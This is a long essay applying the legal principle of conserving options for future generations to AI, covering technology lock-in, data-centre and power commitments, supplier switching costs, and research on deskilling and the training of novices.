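# Leaving future generations a choice: AI, path dependence and the conservation of options

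## The duty to leave options and how choices become hard to undo

Intergenerational equity is the idea that generations owe one another fairness. Lawyers have developed it mostly for the environment, where one generation can drain an aquifer or wipe out a species and leave the next without it. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar worry. Companies and governments are building data centres, publishing AI models, handing skilled work to machines and writing rules around systems that are only a few years old. People born later will live with the results, and some alternatives they might have preferred may no longer be open to them.

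Edith Brown Weiss, a professor of international law at Georgetown University, gives the best-known account of a duty to keep options open for future generations. She calls this duty the conservation of options.

### Each generation as trustee and beneficiary

In *The Planetary Trust*, Brown Weiss (1984) applied the law of trusts to the planet's natural and cultural resources. In a trust, a trustee manages property for the good of a beneficiary. In her account, every generation is both a beneficiary, which may use the resources it inherits, and a trustee, which must look after them for later generations.

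Her model is the charitable trust. Bustami (2022), in *The Legal Relationship between Present and Future Generations*, explains that this form suits the purpose better than a private trust because it can last indefinitely and serve people nobody can yet name. A private trust normally needs definite beneficiaries and cannot run for ever. The fit is imperfect because an attorney general normally enforces a charitable trust, and humanity as a whole has no such officer.

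Trust law requires a trustee to be careful with the property, but it doesn't settle how much a generation should hand on. In *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, Brown Weiss addresses this by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. A generation must choose a rule for using the planet without knowing whether it will live near the beginning of human history or near the end. It would reject a rule that lets early generations run down the inheritance, because it might come late. Forbidding all use would be bad for nearly everyone, since each generation would save for successors who must save in their turn. She concludes that such a generation would want the planet passed on in at least as good a condition as it was received. Other writers would set the standard higher or lower, but the principles follow from hers.

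### Options, quality and access

The three principles are conservation of options, conservation of quality and conservation of access. *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources* (Brown Weiss, 1993) restates the first as a duty on each generation to keep the natural and cultural resource base diverse enough that later people can solve their own problems and satisfy their own values without undue restriction. Conservation of quality requires that the environment be in no worse condition overall than before, so cleaner water in one place can make up for dirtier water in another. Conservation of access gives people fair rights to use the inheritance, both within and between generations. Here Brown Weiss objects to a generation that treats an essential resource as free and leaves its successors to pay an extraordinary price once the resource runs short.

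Options and quality can be lost separately. *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, a longer statement of the theory published by the United Nations University, illustrates this with a trust fund that holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps the shares for those of weaker firms in the same industries, the fund loses value but stays as diverse as before. If he instead puts everything into a single oil company, the fund may keep its value, but the paper still counts the heirs as worse off because everything they own now depends on one business.

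Brown Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, a reprint of an earlier paper with a new introduction, points out that farmers have widely adopted crop strains that yield more but withstand a changing climate less well, while many of the wild varieties that could help agriculture adapt are disappearing. Farmers get better harvests for now, but their successors will have fewer varieties to work with if the climate becomes less favorable.

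Brown Weiss held these principles to four criteria:

- They should let people today use resources, though not at great expense to later generations, and should not demand great sacrifices of people today either.
- They should be reasonably clear in application.
- They should not require anyone to predict the values of future generations.
- They should be consistent with the cultural traditions of different countries.

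Some critics find the doctrine's legal content too vague, which is an objection under the second criterion. According to Bustami, more of them doubt its underlying ideas, such as the claim that future generations can have rights. The third criterion matters most to an argument about options. A trustee who cannot tell whether the heirs will want timber, pasture or a nature reserve can still pass on land that could become any of these. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination made a similar point in *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), writing that we can only make assumptions about the principles and values people not yet born will hold, and that the choice will ultimately be theirs.

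The criterion is harder to meet in full than it looks, because somebody has to decide which resources are worth keeping, and that takes some view of what people will need. *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* advises extreme caution about a dam that would destroy a unique natural resource, because future generations might pay a great deal to keep it. This is a guess about their preferences, but a modest one. A principle that rests on modest guesses (people will need water, and some will care about rare places) is much safer than one that requires knowing how they will want to live.

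Brown Weiss considers a preservation model, under which everything must stay as it is. She traces it to an old English doctrine on rivers that let landowners use a stream only if those downstream received the same water in the same condition. Followed strictly, the doctrine favours the last owner before the sea, who has no one downstream to owe anything to. Brown Weiss allows that the model may suit certain unique natural resources but finds it generally at odds with economic development and better living standards. She is equally critical of the opposite view, that a generation may consume all it likes because the extra wealth will benefit its successors too.

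One objection is that keeping options open in practice means keeping the status quo, which would hurt the poor most. The reply is that a generation can also conserve options by inventing substitutes or using a resource more efficiently, which Brown Weiss includes in the principle itself. On Bustami's reading, later generations can claim diversity comparable to what earlier generations had, but not the identical collection of things.

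Brown Weiss wants to preserve the part of diversity that makes an ecosystem most robust, rather than as much diversity as possible. A monoculture, meaning a single crop grown over a large area, is vulnerable to a change in climate, but she adds that maximizing diversity can make an ecosystem unstable too. Nobody can therefore judge any kind of inheritance, ecological or not, by counting the options in it. A community with forty choices that all depend on one power line may be worse off than a community with five that do not.

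### Extending the principle to AI

Brown Weiss developed the conservation of options for natural and cultural resources, so applying it to AI extends it. She took "cultural" broadly, and her list of things worth conserving includes what traditional peoples know about useful plants and animals, ecosystems and living in harsh climates. *Alternative approaches* goes a little further and lists the destruction of libraries, gene banks and knowledge essential to understanding natural and social systems as likely violations of what later generations are owed. The doctrine therefore already includes human know-how, but it does not obviously include supply contracts, computing infrastructure or administrative rules.

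Forty years after her first article, Brown Weiss (2024) asked in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* that the trust explicitly cover newer dangers, including AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and cyber technology. Her concern there is with threats to the human environment and the health of the planet. Her article gives a reason to bring AI under the trust, but it does not argue that dependence on AI could take choices away from later generations.

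A closer precedent is Article 2 of UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997), which covers freedom of choice in political, economic and social systems, as well as cultural and religious diversity. That scope is about as broad as the extension to AI needs. However, the wording is weaker than that of Article 1, which gives present generations "the responsibility" of safeguarding needs and interests. Article 2 only calls it important to make every effort.

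The case for extending the principle to AI rests on its purpose. If we keep crop varieties so that our descendants can solve their problems in their own way, it is hard to see why their ability to run a court or a clinic in their own way should not count too. But the doctrine has a limit. *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* confines the constraints to long-term environmental damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse, because concern for the future could otherwise be used to oppose any proposal for change. Applying the principle to AI means dropping the word "environmental", but the rest of the limit ought to stay. AI will also create options that nobody has now, and a doctrine that accepts substitutes has to count those as well. A complaint under this principle therefore has to show more than that AI changes how people live. It has to identify a loss that successors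 could not easily make good, which requires some care about what "could not" means.

### How a choice stops being available

An *option* is a course of action or way of living that a person, community or society could take up. A *feasible option* is one they could take up without more expense or hardship than they can bear. Many options are not feasible. Writing about regions that have pumped out their groundwater, Brown Weiss remarks that other sources of water are available in theory, but not readily or at an acceptable cost. Farmers there are allowed to use these sources but cannot afford to. A generation's *opportunity set* is all the feasible options it has at a given time, and that set can shrink a great deal without any new prohibition.

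It often shrinks through *path dependence*, a process in which earlier choices change the difficulty or availability of later ones. For example, a tax office might buy an AI system to check returns. In the first year, its examiners still know how to do the job, and the office could easily cancel the contract. Then it stops replacing examiners who retire and rearranges its records to suit the software. The legislature, seeing how quickly returns are now processed, writes a tax code too intricate to apply by hand. Each step may be sensible, but each adds to the *switching cost*, which is the money, time and lost function it would take to change to something else.

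*Lock-in* is the strong form of path dependence, where leaving the chosen path has become impossible or prohibitively expensive. The tax office reaches it when switching would cost more than the public could reasonably bear. That point depends on who is paying. A rich country might rebuild its corps of examiners during a budget surplus, while a poor one with the same software could not. So the wealth a generation leaves behind does count in its favour, because richer successors can afford to reverse more of its choices.

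Path dependence is not wrong in itself. Any use of a resource rules out some other use, at least for a while. *Alternative approaches* mentions land under solar panels, which cannot grow crops while the panels are in place. But the panels can be removed, and they may save scarcer fuels in the meantime. The problem is commitments that successors cannot get out of, which come in three grades.

Some losses are irreversible, and the standard example is the extinction of a species. In AI, the clearest example is the release of an *open-weight model*, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, and a later generation cannot choose to take the model out of circulation.

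In other cases, reversing a choice is possible but too expensive. Polluted groundwater can be cleaned in principle, but Brown Weiss calls the contamination essentially irreversible when removal is expensive enough. The tax office is a similar case involving AI. Engineers could replace its software and instructors could train new examiners, but the country would have to go without a good part of its revenue while they worked.

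A choice can also be hard to undo because reversing it takes a long time, even when money is available. Brown Weiss notes that a lake such as Superior may need decades, or even a century, to flush out toxic substances. More money would not speed this up very much. Similarly, suppose that hospitals let AI read all their scans and stop training radiologists. A government that changed its mind could fund new training places immediately, but the first specialists would still take years to qualify. Patients who needed a radiologist in the meantime would not have that option. If the delay is so long that the last experienced radiologists retire before training restarts, there may be nobody left to teach new ones.

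The grades of irreversibility call for different precautions. People can protect against a loss that nobody can undo only before the decision is made. Where reversal would be prohibitively expensive, they can lower the cost in advance, for instance by keeping records in a form that other software can read. Where it would be slow, they need to start early or keep a small number of people practised in the skills needed.

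People can lose the means to choose something, or they can lose the wish to choose it. Suppose AI has decided all minor court cases in a town for fifty years. In one case, the residents want human judges back, and argue and vote for them, but find that no one in the region knows how to conduct a hearing. They have lost an option. In another case, there are trained judges within easy reach, but the residents grew up with AI tutors that taught them to distrust human judgment, so it never occurs to them to ask for a judge. These residents still have the option, but someone has fixed their values. The duty to conserve options is owed to the residents in the first case. It offers very little to those in the second, although the two problems can reinforce each other, since people who have never watched a judge at work have less reason to want one.

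## Data centres, power supply and suppliers that are costly to leave

Equipment and supply contracts are the most visible way today's spending on AI could bind later generations. Economists have argued for forty years about how tightly such commitments bind, mostly using older examples such as typewriters and railways. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard account of how a technology gets locked in.

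### How a small lead becomes lock-in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled two technologies, A and B, that compete for the same users. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each takes whichever is worth more to them when they arrive and keeps it.

A technology's value to a user combines the user's own liking for it with a benefit that grows with the number of people who already have it, because a widely used technology tends to get improved. Economists call this effect increasing returns to adoption. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a user who prefers technology B will switch to technology A once A's lead in adopters is larger than the user's extra liking for B divided by the value that each earlier adopter adds.

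Suppose a user values B at 10 and A at 4, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. A lead of 12 adopters for A would offset the difference of 6. If 30 people have taken A and 18 have taken B, both are worth 19 to her. If one more person takes A before she arrives, A is worth 19.5, and she chooses it even though she prefers B. Everyone after her who prefers B will do the same, and people who prefer A have no reason to leave it, so nobody takes B from then on.

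If the people who prefer A feel just as strongly, either technology can win, and the outcome is settled after about 150 adopters on average. Once A is six adopters ahead, it wins about three times in four, even if it leads only because of who happened to arrive first.

Leaving also gets more expensive after the contest is over. When A leads by 20, a subsidy of a little over 4 would bring the next B-lover back to B, but when A leads by 100, it would take more than 44. B is still for sale, but choosing it is no longer feasible. This is why Arthur thought ordinary taxes and subsidies would do little once a market had locked in. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) adds that a subsidy large enough to work could tip the whole market the other way and drive out the technology that had been winning. He suggested that a public authority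 could instead pay for people to try promising but less popular technologies.

Many technologies do not become more attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. When returns diminish like this, users divide among the alternatives and early accidents have no lasting effect. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market for this reason. His model therefore gives little reason to think that data centres will lock a country into one source of power, although they may still leave it with plants that it has to pay for.

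AI models look more like the case of increasing returns. A popular model attracts compatible tools and experienced staff, and its revenue helps pay for the next version. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies Arthur's idea to how people work with AI. Each person saves some effort by handing over a task without checking the result. If enough people do this, shared standards of accuracy fall, and everyone may end up worse off than if they had all kept checking. Hila's argument is theoretical, so it offers an explanation of how this habit might become fixed but no measure of how far that has happened.

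### The dispute over harmful lock-in

In the example above, one group gets its favourite and the other does not, and society as a whole may be no worse off. Arthur also described a case where everyone loses. In the figures Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Each new user compares their current values and picks A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

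The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often make this mistake. If B will be much better, its owner can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss later. Arthur leaves this out of his model because he assumes that nobody owns the technologies. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history shapes what people use, but they note that some choices last a long time without doing damage, and others turn out badly for reasons that nobody could have known at the time. They see a real market failure only where people knew of a better path that was feasible and worth taking, and still did not take it. They consider such cases very hard to establish.

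The best-known test case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the cost of retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout was recovered within ten days. If that were right, offices had been wasting money for decades by keeping QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the experiments were unreliable, and according to Puffert they pointed to other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at between two and six per cent, which might never cover the cost of retraining. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior options had no empirical support in private markets, though they added that less was known outside markets. This qualification matters for AI because public bodies such as courts and tax offices have no competitors to lose customers to.

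David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that their definition leaves almost nothing to find. If everyone would gain by leaving a bad arrangement, even after paying the full cost, sensible people would leave, and the arrangement wouldn't last long enough for anyone to study it. The worrying cases are those where leaving costs too much, perhaps because of an earlier decision. David also pointed out that governments can sometimes arrange a move that individuals cannot. Sweden did this in 1967, when it moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day.

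I think David's position is stronger for the purpose of conserving options. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether people passed up an improvement they could have had, whereas successors will want to know what it costs them to leave. Leaving can be enormously expensive even if nobody could have known that the original decision was bad. David noted that coordinating people who are already stuck is different from coordinating in advance with people who do not yet exist. The owner of a better technology can offer today's buyers a discount, but cannot collect from buyers who will be born in 2060.

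The critics are still right about a good deal. Companies own most leading AI models, so a better rival usually has someone with money to promote it. Anyone who claims that society is stuck with an inferior model should be able to explain why nobody can profit by selling a better one. It would also be unfair to blame the present generation for harm it could not foresee, which is one reason to work on predicting harm. David advised governments to try to delay irreversible commitments until more is known, keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like.

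### What makes a technology hard to correct

It is hard to know how long to wait. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described what people now call the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, we can change it easily but cannot yet predict its effects on society. By the time we can see those effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is very hard.

Some technologies avoid the dilemma more easily than others. Collingridge associates inflexibility with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A nuclear power programme has all four, whereas a bicycle workshop has none, and its owner can close it quickly if it turns out to be a mistake.

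Lead times in AI vary widely. A developer can train a new model in months, and a customer can sometimes change models in an afternoon. A large data centre commonly takes a couple of years to build, and a new transmission line may take a decade. Long lead times delay the discovery of mistakes, so planners have to order the next project before they have seen how the last one worked out.

A data centre holds thousands of similar servers that its owner can add or remove in batches, so AI depends less on large, indivisible units than it first appears. A half-built reactor, by contrast, produces no electricity. Training the largest models is an exception because it works best with many chips close together, which pushes developers towards very large sites. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

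*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues. A developer that has spent this much has a strong reason to defend its product. Its customers have spent much less and can leave more easily, at least until they have rebuilt their own work around the model.

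AI looks most like the technologies Collingridge worried about in its dependence on special infrastructure. Schön and colleagues also report a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that worldwide demand from data centres will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70 per cent of capacity. Forecasts of electricity demand have often been wrong, but utilities have to rely on them when they decide what to build, and the infrastructure will remain even if the forecast was mistaken.

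### Chips wear out long before power plants

All this should be treated as several separate commitments, because the parts last for very different lengths of time and some are much easier to repurpose. The lifetimes below are rough, and individual cases vary a good deal.

| Asset | Rough lifetime | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Five or six years in company accounts | Other heavy computing |
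| Data centre buildings | Twenty to thirty years or more | Ordinary cloud services |
| Power plants | Thirty to forty years for gas, sixty or more for nuclear | Supply homes and industry |
| Long-term power contracts | Ten to twenty years | The buyer may be able to resell the power |

The short life of chips weakens the strongest claims of lock-in. If everyone stopped buying chips, most of the present stock would be worn out or obsolete within about ten years. A generation that wanted less AI could reduce it mostly by not replacing equipment. Puffert calls this dependence on existing equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because obsolete equipment can hold people back only for as long as it lasts.

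A standard, however, can survive long after the equipment that first used it. Railways still use a track width that George Stephenson took over from horse-drawn coal carts, because they replace track and wagons at different times and each new piece has to fit the old ones. Something similar could happen with AI chips. Engineers have written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, the programming system of the chip maker Nvidia, so a buyer replacing worn-out Nvidia chips has a reason to choose Nvidia again. Chips have short lives, so successors will often have a chance to switch suppliers. They can do so only if the software will run on other chips, and this is fairly cheap to arrange early on.

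Power contracts can outlast several generations of chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, planned to restart. Microsoft will probably replace its servers three times in that period. If it stops needing the power, someone else may well want it, so such a deal could leave successors with more options. A gas plant would be harder for them to deal with, since they would have to either burn the gas or pay for an idle plant.

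The contract determines who pays for power lines if the data centres they were built for use less electricity than expected. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator required large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had asked for, whether or not they used it, for up to twelve years. The rule protects other customers from paying for lines built to serve demand that later falls, but only for part of the lines' life, which will be much longer than twelve years.

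Schön and colleagues argue that most of what they call AI's systemic environmental risk comes from the way it becomes part of other infrastructure and institutions, rather than from the electricity and water it uses directly. They base this on a literature review and six interviews, which they offer as illustrations rather than proof. Still, their argument is consistent with the lifetimes above. A country can let its servers wear out without much trouble if nothing essential runs on them, but once its hospitals and payment systems do, it will have to keep replacing the servers even if it no longer wants them.

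### What it costs to change supplier

Switching AI suppliers can be hard for a firm. Its staff may have spent months adapting their instructions to one model, and it may have trained a customised version that it cannot take with it. It will also have to test the replacement on its own work before trusting it. Switching could take a year if the firm uses AI to handle insurance claims, but should be fairly easy if it only uses AI to draft emails.

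Suppose an insurer pays a supplier £1 million a year and a rival offers the same service for £800,000. If moving costs £1.5 million, the insurer needs seven and a half years to get its money back. Few managers will plan that far ahead when prices and models change every few months, so the insurer stays. Its current supplier can also work this out and raise the price somewhat without losing the customer.

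Governments face the same obstacles to switching and some extra ones. Procurement rules slow them down, security officials have to approve each new system, and a benefits office cannot shut for a month while it changes software. Administrative rules can also come to depend on the supplier's system, which is a larger problem than changing supplier. Small governments have less bargaining power too, because their whole annual contract may matter very little to the supplier.

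Software may also make suppliers harder to leave. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI systems do more of the writing and maintenance of programs, control over the means of producing software becomes strategically important, and new path dependencies form around it. A ministry that depends on a supplier for its software could then also depend on a supplier for the ability to change it.

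The European Union has tried to lower some of these costs by law. Its Data Act, adopted in 2023, has applied since September 2025 to cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally have thirty days to complete the move. If that is technically unfeasible, they can take up to seven months but must explain why. From January 2027, they may no longer charge customers for switching. These rules are sensible and address a real abuse, since charging customers to get their own data back discourages them from leaving.

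The Act makes it free to transfer data, but other obstacles to switching AI providers remain. Customers can take their own data with them, but they have no right to the provider's trade secrets, which would normally include the model itself. A provider can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Customers also still have to find a new provider, retrain their staff and rewrite the instructions that worked well with the old model, and no law on data transfer can remove that work.

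It is also written for customers who want to leave, but sometimes the supplier ends the service. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor offers models from several developers, so its customers could switch to another one. They may have to adjust their habits and check that the new model is as good at their kind of work, but they can keep using the tool. A company that had built its product on OpenAI's models alone would be in much more trouble, even if it could easily export its data.

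Keeping a second supplier costs money, and in most years it looks like waste. It is worth much more if the customer runs some work through the second supplier from time to time, because an untested backup may fail when it is needed. It also helps if the two suppliers use different models, since systems built on the same model can share its faults. For a public service, the contract could require a supplier to give enough notice before withdrawing for the service to move its work elsewhere.

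## How skills pass between generations and how automation can interrupt them

A public service that loses its AI supplier may be able to go back to having its own staff do the work instead of finding another supplier, but only while enough people still know how. Researchers use the term *deskilling* when people get worse at a skill for lack of practice. A skill can also disappear because experts retire without having taught anyone, even if their own ability never declined. This is a greater threat to later generations than deskilling, since a rusty expert can practise again, but deskilling is easier to measure.

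### Experienced doctors without their software

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video, and it seems to help doctors find adenomas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

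Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI software in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After introducing the software, the centres used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the unassisted examinations, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

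If the software caused this drop, it lowered very experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth in three months. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the two groups of patients differed, and that the paper did not make clear how patients came to be in the later group. The paper also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

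At least one of the differences between the groups strengthens the finding. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found more in it. The detection rate with the software is harder to interpret. It was 25.3 per cent, according to Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, a press release on the study, and this is lower than the centres had managed without the software a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors had got so much worse that the software could not make up for it. Or perhaps the patients who came that winter had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall in unassisted detection has nothing to do with skill. This gap is also small enough to be chance.

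Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from regular use of AI. Zhou thought this was hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no other study that directly tested doctors' unassisted performance after they had worked with AI. He chose his sources alone and left out preprints, so he may have missed some. Still, the direct clinical evidence that AI erodes medical skill comes from one study of 19 doctors over six months. No one knows whether these doctors lost an ability or only the habit of searching carefully. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a spot may search less carefully on days when it is off, and may recover within weeks of giving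 up the software. In that case, a hospital would have to be careful about switching its software off, but the next generation would still have the option of working without it.

### Learning with an assistant at hand

Someone who never acquired a skill cannot recover it by practising again. Experiments on learning are therefore more relevant to the concern about future generations than studies of skill loss, and there are more of them.

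Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, had to learn Trio, a programming library none of them knew, some with an AI assistant and some without. They all completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz. InfoQ (2026) gives the average scores as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The likely reason for the gap in scores, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, is that programmers without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio and apparently learned how it works by sorting them out. The result is easier to believe because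 it is awkward for a company that sells AI to programmers. It is also worrying, because people need to be good at finding errors to check what an AI has written.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar gap among 55 students. Straight after the session, 85 per cent of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 48 per cent of those who had used it. At a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, against 4 per cent of those who had worked without it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks and people tend to remember what they have typed themselves. Students can also understand a program without remembering a line of it.

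Other trials found no harm, and one found a clear benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several of them, includes an experiment with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with an AI code generator later did as well without it as those who had never used it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised the test scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation. Students with AI gained about a quarter more, though they were not supposed to use it in the test. Some broke this rule, but the advantage remains when the researchers exclude them, and part of it lasted at least a week.

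Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how people use the assistant. In the trial that found a benefit, students who asked it to explain concepts did well, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains as soon as they had to work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also cites trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate results but harmed their later performance without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern.

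Because the participants chose for themselves how to use AI, we cannot conclude that asking for explanations makes it safe for learners. A student who asks why an answer is right might have learned anyway. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar problem. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked, but those who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

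*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement in most users, but not in those who had reached elite contests. The likely explanation is that contests that forbid AI select people who use it to practise better rather than to avoid practice. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that exams without AI could give learners a reason to acquire the skill themselves.

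### When the best experts take fewer novices

A programmer who does badly on a quiz about Trio can still read the manual, but some of what experts know isn't in any manual. A senior banker may see that a set of accounts looks wrong before she can say why. This is *tacit knowledge*, skill that nobody can fully write down, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it. A junior banker who fills in spreadsheets accepts long hours partly because she is learning from her seniors. If software fills in the spreadsheets, the bank has less reason to hire her.

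In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy in which everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert runs one project, which consists of a fixed amount of routine work. Machines do part of this work and novices do the rest. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert.

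In Ide's illustration, a project contains 2.7 units of routine work and machines can do 1 unit, so each expert needs 1.7 novices. There are equal numbers of novices and experts, so the best 59 per cent of experts take all the novices and the others run no projects. The novices learn from these better experts, so the next generation of experts is more skilled on average than the last. With the spread of talent that Ide assumes, output grows by about 30 per cent per period. His discount rate suggests that a period is about ten years.

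Now suppose machines can do another 0.5 units, so each expert needs only 1.2 novices. All the novices still find work, because weaker experts who previously had no novices can now hire them. But the novices who work for these weaker experts learn less than they would have from the best experts, and they later become weaker mentors themselves. Growth falls to just under 10 per cent per period.

Ide compares output after automation with what it would have been without it, *t* periods after the machines arrive. The ratio is

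(m/h)^Δ × r^−(1−θ) × r^(θt), where r = 1 − Δ/(N − I).

Here N is the work in a project, I is the part machines could already do, and Δ is the newly automated part. Ide sets the productivity of machines, m, at 2 and that of novices, h, at 1. The share of novice places that each project keeps, r, is 1.2/1.7, or about 0.71. Ide sets θ, which is larger when there are more outstanding experts, at 0.5.

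| Periods after adoption | Gain from better machines | Gain from more experts working | Effect of slower learning | Output relative to no automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 0.71 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Both gains are immediate and stay the same size. The loss starts at zero and grows, because the best experts train fewer successors in every period. After three periods the loss has offset the gains, and one period later output is 16 per cent lower than it would have been.

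Output keeps growing in this example, so no generation is poorer than its parents. Later generations lose part of what they would otherwise have had, and earlier ones get a large benefit. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the future counts. At Ide's discount rate of 4 per cent a year, and leaving aside the cost of the machines, automation reduces the total value of present and future output by between a sixth and a fifth. At 5 per cent a year, it would increase the total by about 7 per cent. Economists often disagree about discount rates by more than one percentage point, so the example is not enough to decide whether a government should discourage automation. It does show how a generation could leave its successors with worse mentors without putting anybody out of work.

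Novices cannot pay the best experts to take them on, even though they would gain a great deal from it. They have no savings, and a bank will not lend against knowledge that it can neither verify nor repossess. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The best experts therefore have little reason to consider what novices would go on to earn and teach with training.

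Ide finds the opposite result in several cases. If machines save experts a lot of time, the best experts may run more projects and train more novices in total. This happens only if machines are much more productive than novices and the remaining human work doesn't hold up the whole project. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also speeds up learning, if the tasks are valuable enough for experts to adopt it. Automating a chore that teaches nothing doesn't harm learning. Experts who supervise fewer novices may also teach each of them better.

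The model probably overstates how much mentors matter, since people also learn from books and from their own mistakes. Ide also mentions, but does not model, the possibility that AI could teach some tacit knowledge. A system trained on thousands of cases might be an improvement for a novice whose only alternative is a mediocre mentor.

### What has happened to entry-level jobs

Ide's mechanism depends on where young workers go, but most studies measure only whether fewer of them have jobs. In the evidence Ide summarises, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms using generative AI had reduced junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a relative decline of 16 per cent among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread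 Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 at 19 per cent.

Other researchers disagree. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that employment and wages had risen for younger workers as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the study's data were too coarse to reveal a decline. De Souza (2025) found that in Brazil AI seemed to displace young people in administrative jobs but help those in production. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers used chatbots widely, with little measurable effect on earnings. The results may differ because the studies cover different countries and occupations, and it is still early. There is good evidence that junior hiring has fallen at some firms, but not that entry-level work has collapsed in general.

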